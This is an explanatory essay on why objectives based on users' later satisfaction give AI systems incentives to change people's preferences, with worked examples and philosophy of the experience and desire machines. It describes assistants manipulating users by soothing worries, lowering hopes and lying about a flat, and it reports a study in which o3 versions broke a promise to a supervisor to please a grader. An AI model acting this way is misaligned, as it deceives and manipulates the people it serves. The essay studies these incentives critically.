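# Incentives for AI systems to change the preferences of the people they serve

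## Serving someone whose wants can change

An AI system that works for a person can also affect what that person wants. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a user sees next, can do this, and so can chatbots, much as teachers, friends and advertisers can. This becomes a problem when developers judge the system by how content the person is, because the system can then score well either by giving people what they wanted or by changing them until they are content with what they get. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have asked when an objective gives a system an incentive to change the person, and whether any other objective avoids this while still letting the system do much good.

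Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must go against either her earlier request or her current one. Now suppose developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her every week to eat well. It therefore soothes her and goes along with a routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up "truly satisfied" and approves of the influence that made her so, though she might have found this outcome horrifying at the start.

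Changing either what someone wants or what they have can close the gap between the two. Alice wants to be healthy but eats badly. Better meals would change what she has, while reassurance would change what she wants or fears. People regularly change their own wants, often wisely. Someone who will never play the violin for a living, for example, may do well to stop wanting to. But Alice had asked for help with her meals, and the assistant reassured her instead because its training favoured whatever left her more satisfied.

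### What can change in a person

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf an AI system acts, in this case Alice. A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of advanced AI, explains the idea with two films. Each film shows a future life that the viewer might lead, in enough detail that watching it amounts to living through it. The viewer then favours one life or is indifferent between them. Preferences in this sense include everything a person cares about, however far in the future.

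Beliefs are about which outcomes will occur. If the assistant convinces Alice that fast food does no harm, she might happily order it while still preferring a long life to a convenient dinner. Her preferences are the same and only a belief has changed. Or she may still know what fast food does to her but no longer mind, which is a change in preference. She may also just be less anxious than she was, which is a change in emotion. Carroll and colleagues use the term *cognitive state* for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The broad term is useful because an assistant's score can rise whichever of these it changes.

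People also do not always know their own preferences. Russell had never tasted durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some compare to sewage, so he did not know whether he would like it. If he had tried it and loved it, he would have learned something about himself. He calls this preference update and separates it from preference change, which does not come from better evidence about one's preferences. Drugs or brain surgery could cause an extreme case of preference change. Alice might say she has learned that she never cared about her health as much as she thought, and she might be right. Developers who saw only her orders and ratings would have a hard time telling whether she had learned this or her preferences had changed.

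*Satisfaction* is how well things are going by a person's own standards at a given time. People also use the word for the person's report of this, such as a star rating, which is often all that developers can collect. *Endorsement* is a person's judgement that what was done, or what they have become, is good. Satisfaction, reports of it and endorsement can differ in fairly ordinary situations. Suppose the assistant orders a burger, it arrives cold, and Alice, who is busy, taps five stars to clear the screen. She has reported satisfaction that she doesn't feel. On another evening she enjoys the burger, which is just what she wanted, but thinks that an assistant she had asked for help should never have ordered it. She is satisfied but doesn't endorse what the assistant did. If the assistant gets her out of bed for a run in the rain, she might give it one star at six in the morning, when all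 she wants is to go back to sleep, but fully endorse what it did by lunchtime.

Even a sincere answer about what someone prefers depends on when they are asked. Russell recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in unpleasantly cold water, at 14 degrees Celsius, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, the great majority chose the longer one. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember mainly the worst and last moments of an experience and mostly neglect how long it lasted. A machine built to minimize discomfort moment by moment would therefore stop after 60 seconds, while one built to provide the experience people later prefer would add the extra 30. Russell does not think the later preference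 is simply wrong, because memories affect the rest of a person's life and people don't have to value an experience by adding up its moments.

What makes Alice's case hard is that by the end nothing has come apart. Her reports are sincere, she is satisfied, and she endorses what the assistant did. The only objection comes from Alice at the time she gave the instruction. (Philosophers have a relative of this case in the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences they would like.)

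### Rewards, policies and horizons

An assistant like Alice's can influence what she wants without intending to manipulate her, if doing so raises the score it was trained to maximize. A *reward function* assigns a score to each step of a system's behaviour. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Optimization is the search for a policy with a high total score. In reinforcement learning, a common way of doing this, the system tries various actions, and training makes those that raised the score more likely in future. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward counts towards the total.

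Suppose a kitchen robot's reward is the score out of ten that its owner gives each dinner. One policy is to reheat a ready meal every night, which earns 6 a night. Another is to make a difficult stew every night, which earns 2 on the first night, when the robot burns it, and 9 on every night after that. The ready meal earns more over a horizon of one night (6 to 2) or two (12 to 11). Over three nights the stew earns more (20 to 18), and its lead grows by 3 points with each further night. So the best policy can depend on the horizon even when the reward function stays the same, and a long horizon favours policies that give up some reward early to gain more later.

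The totals in this example would be the same whether the robot's cooking improved, as readers would naturally assume, or the robot kept burning the stew and the owner came to like burnt stew.

Adding up the scores is a choice. Russell points out that researchers first adopted sums of rewards because they were mathematically convenient, and that the technical justifications came later. A person might prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, although the first series adds up to 40 and the second to 50. This limitation of the model is separate from the problem with the burnt stew, which concerns whose taste determines the scores, and when.

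### Why leave the verdict until later?

Scoring a system by people's later satisfaction can give it an incentive to change their preferences, but people use this method mostly because the obvious alternative, writing down in advance what the system should do, works badly. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that anyone asked in the street what they want from a self-driving car would say that it should avoid collisions. But a car that is extremely careful about collisions goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat behind a self-driving car that had stopped in a San Francisco street for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Programmers can add more goals, but the list still turns out to be incomplete.

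In a grimmer example from Russell, a household robot looking after hungry children finds the refrigerator empty and could cook the cat, because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but none about its sentimental value. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) compares the general difficulty to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always used to undo the first two.

The parents in the cat example did not think to forbid roasting the cat, but they can easily judge it when they get home. Judging in retrospect covers things nobody thought of beforehand. It also draws on what the person has learned in the meantime, and Carroll and colleagues motivate it with the intuition that people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined over time. Chatbot developers do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers a model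 has already written and training steers the model towards the kind they preferred.

The intuition is sound as long as the system hasn't influenced the preferences of the person judging it. The parents' verdict on the cat is excellent evidence of what they would have said that morning, because nothing the robot did changed how much they cared about cats. Alice's verdict is poor evidence of what she meant by her instruction, because the assistant's soothing helped to produce it. An objective that simply rewards favorable verdicts treats the two alike. Alice may have been worrying too much before, and her earlier self has no special claim to be right. But defending her later verdict on those grounds means claiming that her later preferences are better, rather than that the verdict is evidence of what she asked for. Her satisfaction alone cannot establish that her later preferences are better.

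### Russell's proposal and his warning

Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, made the best-known proposal for building machines around what people want in *Human Compatible*, which sets out three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour, which Russell takes to include choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. Under this proposal, the machine has to keep learning each person's own preferences, rather than follow one ideal set of values that engineers have installed.

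The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. In an example that Quanta Magazine describes, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, Harriet will turn the room down whenever its value to her is negative, which replaces each possible loss with 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking raises the average from +10 to +18. The robot therefore does better by letting Harriet decide, even if that means letting her switch it off.

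This works because the robot learns from Harriet's answer about a preference she had before it asked. Russell recognizes that preferences change, so he wants machines to follow the current preferences of living people. But a machine can then make outcomes and preferences match by changing either the outcomes or the preferences. Russell notes that a machine might influence a person's surroundings so subtly that their preferences gradually become easier to satisfy, and he compares this to the way propaganda fits people to the powers that rule them.

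Russell thinks that social media algorithms already change their users' preferences. These algorithms typically select content to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the system shows. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that the way to do this is to change the user's preferences so that the user becomes more predictable, rather than just to show items the user likes. He suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. The algorithm learns to raise its reward by modifying its environment, which is "the user's mind". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubts that the systems of the day did, since simply showing people what they already liked probably offered much larger gains.

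A user can also be predictable without being satisfied. People click on things that annoy them, and an algorithm that maximizes clicks isn't rewarded for making anyone content. Near the end of the book, Russell says more generally that a machine would set out to modify human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to recommender systems, arguing that training over long horizons gives such systems a direct incentive to shift their users' preferences.

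Russell rejects a complete ban on machines changing human preferences as impossible, because every experience changes a person's preferences a little. A useful household robot, for example, will probably change what its owner wants.

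## Why an objective based on later satisfaction rewards changing the person

A robot that makes soup every night may leave its owner fond of soup and gain nothing by it. Russell's warning is about changes that do raise the machine's score, because optimization favours those. The argument that an objective based on later satisfaction rewards changing the person has five premises:

1. The score depends on the person's cognitive state while the system acts or afterwards.
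2. The system's actions affect that state.
3. Some states that the system can bring about give higher scores than the person's present state, or cost less to satisfy.
4. Nothing in the objective charges for the change.
5. The optimization is strong enough to find behaviour that brings the change about.

When the first four conditions are true, a policy that changes the person can outscore one that serves them as they are. The fifth condition makes training likely to produce such a policy.

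### An invented example: finding a flat

Suppose Priya asks an assistant to find her a flat. She wants ten features, including a garden and a quiet street, and the best flat so far has four of them. After she moves in, she rates the assistant. Its score falls by 10 points for each feature she still wants but doesn't have, and by 1 point for each hour it worked. The assistant needs five hours to find a flat with one more of the features, but only one hour to talk Priya out of wanting a feature.

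| Plan | Hours | Net gain in points | Net gain if each lowered hope costs 5 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for all six missing features | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Search for three, talk her out of three | 18 | 42 | 27 |
| Talk her out of all six | 6 | 54 | 24 |

With no extra penalty, the assistant puts all its effort into talking Priya out of the features she hoped for, and she moves into the flat it had already found. Her rating is perfect under every plan in the table, so developers who see only the rating cannot tell which plan the assistant followed. Searching for a feature loses the assistant 4 more points than talking her out of it, so searching becomes the better option only if the penalty for each lowered hope is more than 4 points. A penalty of 3 would not change the assistant's behaviour.

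The charge needed also depends on which flats are available. If no flat in the city has more than six of the ten features, the assistant can find only two more, and even with a charge of 5 it gains 4 points for each of the other four it talks Priya out of wanting. Only a charge above 9 would stop it. But the assistant would then score higher by letting her go on hoping for a flat that doesn't exist, which a decent letting agent would not do.

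Without the deductions for the assistant's time and the extra charge, every plan would gain 60 points and rank equally. Talking ranks highest because its total deduction is the smallest.

### Testing the premises

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an early analysis of the problem, gives two conditions for a recommender to have an incentive to control its users' opinions: the content must affect the opinions, and the changed opinions must affect the objective. These conditions match the first two premises, and the incentive disappears if either condition fails.

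Developers can stop the score from depending on the person's later state. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, instead of the user's real clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on. If developers fit the model to people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, the score will still reflect that shift. In Priya's case, the developers could score the flat against the list she gave on the first day. But she might discover while viewing flats that street noise doesn't bother her, and a score based on the original list wouldn't take that into account.

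The system may also have little influence over the person. *Performative Power* (2022) analyses how far a firm can alter the behaviour of the people it serves. A firm with hardly any of this power has to respond to how people already behave, because it can't steer them towards behaviour that suits it better. Priya's assistant has less influence over her if she also asks her sister and reads the listings herself. But it is hard to remove all of a system's influence over someone it talks with every day.

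Even when both links hold, the system has an incentive to change the person only if the change raises its score. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes this as a need for both ability and motive. In their work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences yield more engagement than others: more content may be available for them, or they may be strong preferences for one type of content, which produce more engagement than neutral ones. It is very unlikely that every state a system could bring about would score equally well.

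More realistically, the premise could fail because a system that spends time changing someone gives up too much of the reward it could have earned by serving them. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person can change only once and never changes back. They prove that if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a sufficiently long horizon always favours making the change. The lost reward therefore protects people only when the horizon is short. And if someone is already in the highest-scoring state, the system has an incentive to keep them there, even if they would otherwise have moved on.

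The premise that nothing penalizes the change matches common practice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual measures of engagement assign no value to changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total and how fast at each step. It measures the shift against what would have happened under a comparison policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Changes within such a limit still go unpenalized, so if Priya's assistant could lower at most two of her hopes, it would lower exactly two and search for the other four features.

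### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Weak optimization keeps the system from acting on the incentive but does not remove it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this distinction. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

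Suppose talking Priya out of wanting a garden takes several conversations and raises only her final rating. The incentive to do this exists from the start. If training scores each message by her reaction to it, the assistant is never rewarded for the later benefit, and the incentive stays hidden. Scoring whole house hunts would reveal it. The assistant might still not act on the incentive, because it is bad at persuasion or has found an easier way to raise its score.

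Good behaviour is weak evidence that an objective is safe, because a system may fail to act on an incentive due to limited capacity, too little training or luck, and any of these can change in the next version. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, adding a second layer of training that compared several learners could reveal a hidden incentive even though the reward stayed the same.

### Ways to raise the score

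Talking Priya out of a garden is one way to raise the score without changing the flat. Another is to change what she believes about the flat. The assistant might tell her that it gets sun all afternoon, so that she still wants sun but wrongly thinks she has it. She will soon find out, so this works best when the rating comes early or the person can't check. Lowering her standards lasts longer. If the assistant convinces her that gardens are more trouble than they are worth, nothing she discovers after moving in will bring the rating down. Alice's assistant did something similar when it soothed her worries about her health.

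The assistant could also create wants that are easy to meet, for instance by getting Priya to want exposed pipes, which half the cheap flats in the city have. The scoring rule in the example would give it no points for this, because the rule counts only missing features. If the rule instead gave 10 points for each hope fulfilled, the assistant would gain 10 points, minus the deduction for its time, for every easy want it created. Small differences in how developers write the objective can therefore determine which kind of influence it rewards.

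Making a person more predictable raises the score of any system that has to guess what they will do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a system's error after its release into two parts:

error after release = error on people as they are now + change in error because people have changed

*Performative Power* calls it learning when a system gets better at predicting people as they are, and steering when it makes them easier to predict. Suppose a recommender guesses wrongly about 20 clicks in 100 for its current users. A month later their tastes have narrowed, and the same recommender guesses wrongly about only 12. The recommender's predictions haven't adapted, so the whole improvement of 8 clicks in 100 comes from steering. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender could steer users by making them more emotional, since their clicks may then be easier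 to predict. *Performative Power* applies the distinction to objectives in general, so it also covers satisfaction. An assistant can make Priya more satisfied later by learning what she wants or by steering her towards wanting what it has already found.

A system can also raise its measured satisfaction without changing anyone's preferences, by driving away users who are hard to please. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which may improve a recommender's measured performance. Developers reward driving users away if they average the ratings of those who remain, but not if they add the ratings up. If three users give ratings of 9, 8 and 4, losing the third raises the average from 7 to 8.5 but lowers the total from 21 to 17.

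### Influence as a side effect

Suppose a kitchen robot's score depends only on how clean the kitchen is. Frying leaves grease, so the robot steams everything, and after a year its owner, who used to hate steamed food, likes it. Every top-scoring policy changes the owner's taste, but the robot would have scored just as well if that taste had stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues say a system has an incentive to control something only if controlling it is a means of raising the score, so the robot has no incentive to control its owner's taste. Priya's assistant does have an incentive to control her hopes, because its talking would not have raised its score if she had kept all ten. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the kitchen robot, since they say an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every best policy leaves the person different from how they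 would have been if the system had done nothing.

The narrower distinction matters because optimization keeps producing influence that is rewarded. If the developers forbid Priya's assistant to mention gardens, further training will favour whatever other way of lowering her hopes is easiest. By contrast, if someone buys the kitchen robot's owner a fried breakfast every day, nothing in the robot's training favours winning the owner back.

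A system with no incentive to change its users' beliefs may still change them systematically while doing something else, and this side effect can do harm. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) compare some parts of the world to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable in this way, since most people can think for themselves while influences pull them in many directions. Removing the incentive is enough to protect people only where they are similarly hard to change by accident.

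Giving every system the opposite incentive, to keep people's preferences as they are, would be a mistake. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive either way, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### Would people notice and mark the system down?

Carroll and colleagues model a recommender that can show clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead shows the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because its objective includes the later losses. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

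For this protection to work, the person has to notice the influence, mind it, and lower the score within the horizon. People often don't notice. Franklin (2022), in slides for the SafeAI workshop, cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which the experimenters secretly altered the views people had just given. Many participants then changed their views to match the false record. The experiment doesn't show how long such changes last, but it shows that people can fail to notice a change in their own stated opinions. People may also notice the influence and not mind, as Alice did by the end. And if users punish only the influence they detect, training will favour influence that is harder to detect.

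### Does it matter that no one intended it?

The five premises don't require that anyone at the company wanted to change people, because training favours whatever behaviour comes with a high score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale with a language model trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct answers. Some features of the model's internal activity became more or less common during training even though the reward did not score them, and the direction of change was related to whether the feature had correlated with reward at the start. In the same way, training on ratings can favour soothing even if nobody wrote it into the reward.

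Franklin likewise says that the changes recommenders make in their users are often unintended but good for the systems' owners, mainly because they make users more predictable. The lack of intent may well affect how much blame the company deserves, but it does little to reduce the effect on users.

### Must a system seek the reward it was trained on?

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, they strengthen the parts of it that recognize trash, seek it and put it away. The essay concludes that systems trained with reward will not come to value reward itself above all.

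This objection can be true while all five premises hold. If Alice's assistant tends to get high ratings after soothing her, training will strengthen its soothing, whether or not it has any concept of a rating. But the objection does rule out the stronger conclusion that the assistant will look for every possible way to raise its score. It might learn only to soothe, whereas a system that pursued the score itself could look for new ways to change people whenever the old ones stopped working.

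Whether training produces systems of this second kind is partly an empirical question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied it in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

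Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and similar documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on the same story with the preferences swapped. They counted a model as more reward-seeking the more its code style shifted with the grader's preference between the two copies. The story had to include another party because otherwise a model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users wanted the same.

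The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 from four stages of a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, but the way they resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports a test of honesty, in which the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were swapped. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers separately tested a model that had learned to cheat on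 coding tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it. On one coding style, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results make it hard to claim that training on reward never produces reward-seeking. They come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the grader in the invented documents was a program. No task let the model raise its score by changing what a person wanted. But when the grader is a person, a reward-seeking model would have reason to change that person whenever it believed this would raise the rating, even in ways its training had never rewarded.

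## The experience machine and the desire machine

By the end, Alice was content and approved of what her assistant had done. If the assistant still made her worse off, then *well-being*, or how well a life goes for the person living it, must include something besides contentment and approval. Philosophers disagree about what that is. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, compares three accounts. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objectivists hold that certain things, such as loving relationships and developed talents, are good for people whatever they feel or want. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism, and Paul Forrester's desire machine is a similar objection to desire theories.

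### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. A user would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They could choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. In the tank, they would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so the user wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether readers would plug in for life, and expects them to refuse.

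Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in to the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Third, the tank confines its user to a world no deeper than people can construct, and many want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick then imagines a transformation machine, which would make people into whatever sort of person they wished to be. He thinks surely no one would use it and then plug in to the experience machine, so something must matter besides experiences and what one is like.

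The argument applies to any theory on which only how a life feels from the inside matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that this includes hedonism and the view that people do well by *believing* they have what they want. The argument is best understood as an inference to the best explanation. Most people would rather not plug in, and the proposed explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. Nozick's 1989 version adds a more familiar case. Few of us would wish our children a happy life in which critics only pretended to admire their work and their apparently faithful partners were having affairs, even if the children never found out.

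Desire theorists reply that a desire is fulfilled only if the thing wanted actually happens, however sure the person is that it has. The tank therefore leaves most of its users' desires unfulfilled. The person who wanted to write a novel, for example, has not written one.

Nozick doesn't rely on this reply, because he thinks contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it". Someone who wants only pleasant experiences gets exactly what they want in the tank, so a desire theorist, unlike Nozick, has to accept that plugging in is good for them. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonists, it is one for desire theorists too. They also ask whether a desire theorist should want to form a desire to plug in. If wanting the tank would make it good for you, you seem to have a reason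 to start wanting it.

### Forrester's machine

*The desire machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes a machine that leaves the world as it is and uses minor neurosurgery to make the user want everything that happens in it. The user then goes back to ordinary life, where nothing frustrates them any more. They also lose any motive to change anything, and Forrester thinks they slide into a pitiable lethargy.

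The user's desires really do come true in the desire machine, so requiring that they do doesn't rule it out. A user who wants the job they have and the rain falling on them has what they want, and nobody has deceived them. They enjoy it too, so hedonists also have to approve. Forrester thinks that entering the machine would clearly be bad for the user and that this counts against both the desire theory and hedonism.

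The two machines correspond to two ways of scoring an AI system. If developers score it by how content a person feels or says they are, a convincing illusion scores as well as the real thing. Telling Priya that a dark flat is sunny works like a very small experience machine. If developers instead checked whether she really has whatever she now wants, that lie would score nothing, but talking her out of wanting a garden would still get full marks. A system that changed all her desires this way would amount to a desire machine, and it would score well by either method because it would leave her feeling content.

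Users of both machines would approve of their lives afterwards. Someone in the experience machine's tank who believed they had written a great novel would approve of that life, though they might change their mind if told the truth. The desire machine's user would not change their mind, because they want everything that has happened, including the surgery.

### When is a change of desire a change for the better?

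A desire theorist who wants to explain why nobody should enter the desire machine needs a way to tell good changes of desire from bad ones. Ruling out all change would be absurd, since children stop wanting to be astronauts and new parents want many things they never wanted before. Forrester considers four standards, asking only what would be good for the person whose desires change.

One obvious standard for judging a change in desires is what the person wanted before it, because people ordinarily make decisions by what they want at the time. This standard makes almost any loss of a desire look like a mistake, since people tend to bring about what they desire and are less likely to get something once they stop wanting it. It implies that adults should never have given up the desires they had as children. There are exceptions, such as a smoker who wants to be healthy and so has a good reason,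 by their own present desires, to get rid of the craving. But much of growing up isn't supported in this way by what the child wanted, so Forrester's objection still applies to many changes that seem healthy.

Judging by the desires a person has *afterwards* avoids this conservatism. Suppose someone could come to want either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Whichever they come to want, they will then rank it higher, so each choice is better by the desires it produces. It seems natural to break the tie in favour of woodworking, because it is much easier to achieve. But if easy desires are better than hard ones, desires that have already come true are better still, and it would be best to want whatever happens. This standard therefore favours the desire machine. A desire theorist might insist that ease should count only as a tiebreaker, but a pure desire theory seems to have no way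 to rank desires except by how much fulfilment they bring.

A third standard is coherence, meaning how well a person's desires fit together. Under this standard, people should not, for instance, want both a thing and its opposite, want what they know to be impossible, or have a desire they want not to have. A change in desires is rational if it makes the whole set more coherent. The desires the machine produces may fit one another, but they don't coherently extend the user's earlier desires, so the user should not enter it.

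Forrester has three objections to this. First, observation keeps people's beliefs tied to the world, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has suggested that people's judgements of the lives they have actually lived could do it, but the desire machine's user would judge their life very favourably. Second, coherence is the wrong test in other cases. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of what they wanted at five, yet the change is fine. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia, on the other hand, fitted well with his other desires. Third, coherence shows at most that one shouldn't enter the machine, and the desire theorist must still say that life inside would go better. It is hard to see why someone thinking only of their own good should refuse a better life.

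A slower machine might also pass the test. If it adjusted one or two desires a month, each change might fit well enough with the user's other desires, and the user could still end up wanting everything that happens.

### Desires that fit their objects

Forrester's own proposal is that desires can be *fitting* or unfitting. Fear fits things that could harm you, and a belief fits if it is true. He thinks that to desire something is to represent it as good, so a desire fits to the extent that its object is worth desiring. A fulfilled desire then adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting it is:

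well-being = sum of (fittingness of each fulfilled desire)

The desire machine's user wants every injustice in the world and wants everything to stay as it is. Forrester thinks these desires are so unfitting that the total falls, even though far more desires come true.

Whether it does fall depends on the numbers. Suppose someone outside the machine fulfils 100 desires with an average fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 80. Inside, they want everything that happens, which might be a million things. Even if these desires had an average fittingness of only 0.001, the total would be 1,000, far higher than outside. Forrester allows that fulfilling an unfitting desire may still do a person some good, so he can't set all the small numbers to zero. He could make some of them negative, so that wanting an injustice that happens makes a life worse, or he could give up the simple sum. Either way, we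 can't use fittingness to reject the machine without saying much more about the weights.

Forrester acknowledges that this view requires giving up pure subjectivism, the view that nothing outside a person's own attitudes determines what is good for them. He thinks the departure is modest because what is worth desiring can differ between individuals, as dog food is worth desiring for his dog but not for him. But there must still be facts about what each individual ought to want, and many people became desire theorists to do without such facts.

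Whether desires have a standard of this kind is also disputed. *Desire's Own Reasons*, a paper on what makes a desire correct, objects that people's desires don't reliably respond to what seems good in the abstract, and that "good for a person" is too vague until someone says what sort of good it is. It proposes asking instead whether getting the thing would satisfy *the person*, since people can get exactly the ice cream they wanted and still be disappointed. That standard explains why someone should give up a desire that brings only disappointment, but it would not keep anyone out of the desire machine, because its users are delighted with what they get.

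Fittingness also helps little when both desires are worth having. If playing the violin and woodworking are equally worth wanting, how easily each can be satisfied can again decide between them. Forrester's proposal stops people from being led to want injustice, but it still allows large changes in which worthwhile things they want.

### Sour grapes and a steady supply of the drug

The desire machine is an extreme version of a common process in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. *The Desire Machine* mentions the preferences formed this way, which are called *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is a well-known discussion of them, named after the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Strictly speaking, the fox changes a belief about the grapes, not a preference.

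Some adaptation is sensible, as with the violinist who gives up a hopeless ambition. It is much more troubling if a girl stops wanting to go to school because her village doesn't let girls attend. Both now have fewer frustrated desires, so counting fulfilled desires doesn't distinguish them. Fittingness doesn't obviously distinguish them either, since music and education are both worth wanting. The reason the thing was out of reach seems to matter, and neither theory takes this into account.

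*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) quotes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone adds a desire instead of removing one. Parfit offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which will become very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. He will give you ample supplies, so you can always fulfil it in time. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful in itself, and the rest of your life goes on as before. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, the drug makes your life better, because it adds a strong desire and its fulfilment to every day. Parfit thinks this is implausible, and surely it is.

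Parfit suggests counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even if it contained fewer fulfilled desires. Heathwood points out that this brings back another problem. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You get the outcome you most prefer, but not the one that is best for you. Adding up fulfilled desires over a lifetime explains why, since death prevents you from fulfilling later desires, but it also makes the addiction look good.

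Heathwood's solution is to count only desires in which a person is genuinely attracted to something, and to ignore mere dispositions to go and get it. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off, though he finds nothing appealing about doing so. On this view, turning on radios does the man no good, and if the addict likewise feels only a compulsion, the injections do no good either.

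This is a good answer to Parfit's case, but it doesn't work for Forrester's. The desire machine's users are genuinely attracted to what happens, so their desires pass Heathwood's test. Global preferences don't help either, because the machine changes those too, so its users will prefer their life as a whole to any other. One could reject the machine on the basis of global preferences only by using those the person had before entering.

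### How far to trust the reaction

The case against both machines starts from the intuition that nobody should enter them. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested this intuition about the experience machine by reversing the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education recounts it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a program running in an experience machine, and asks whether you would like to come out. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most should say yes. If they mainly prefer the life they know, a tendency called *status quo bias*, many should say no.

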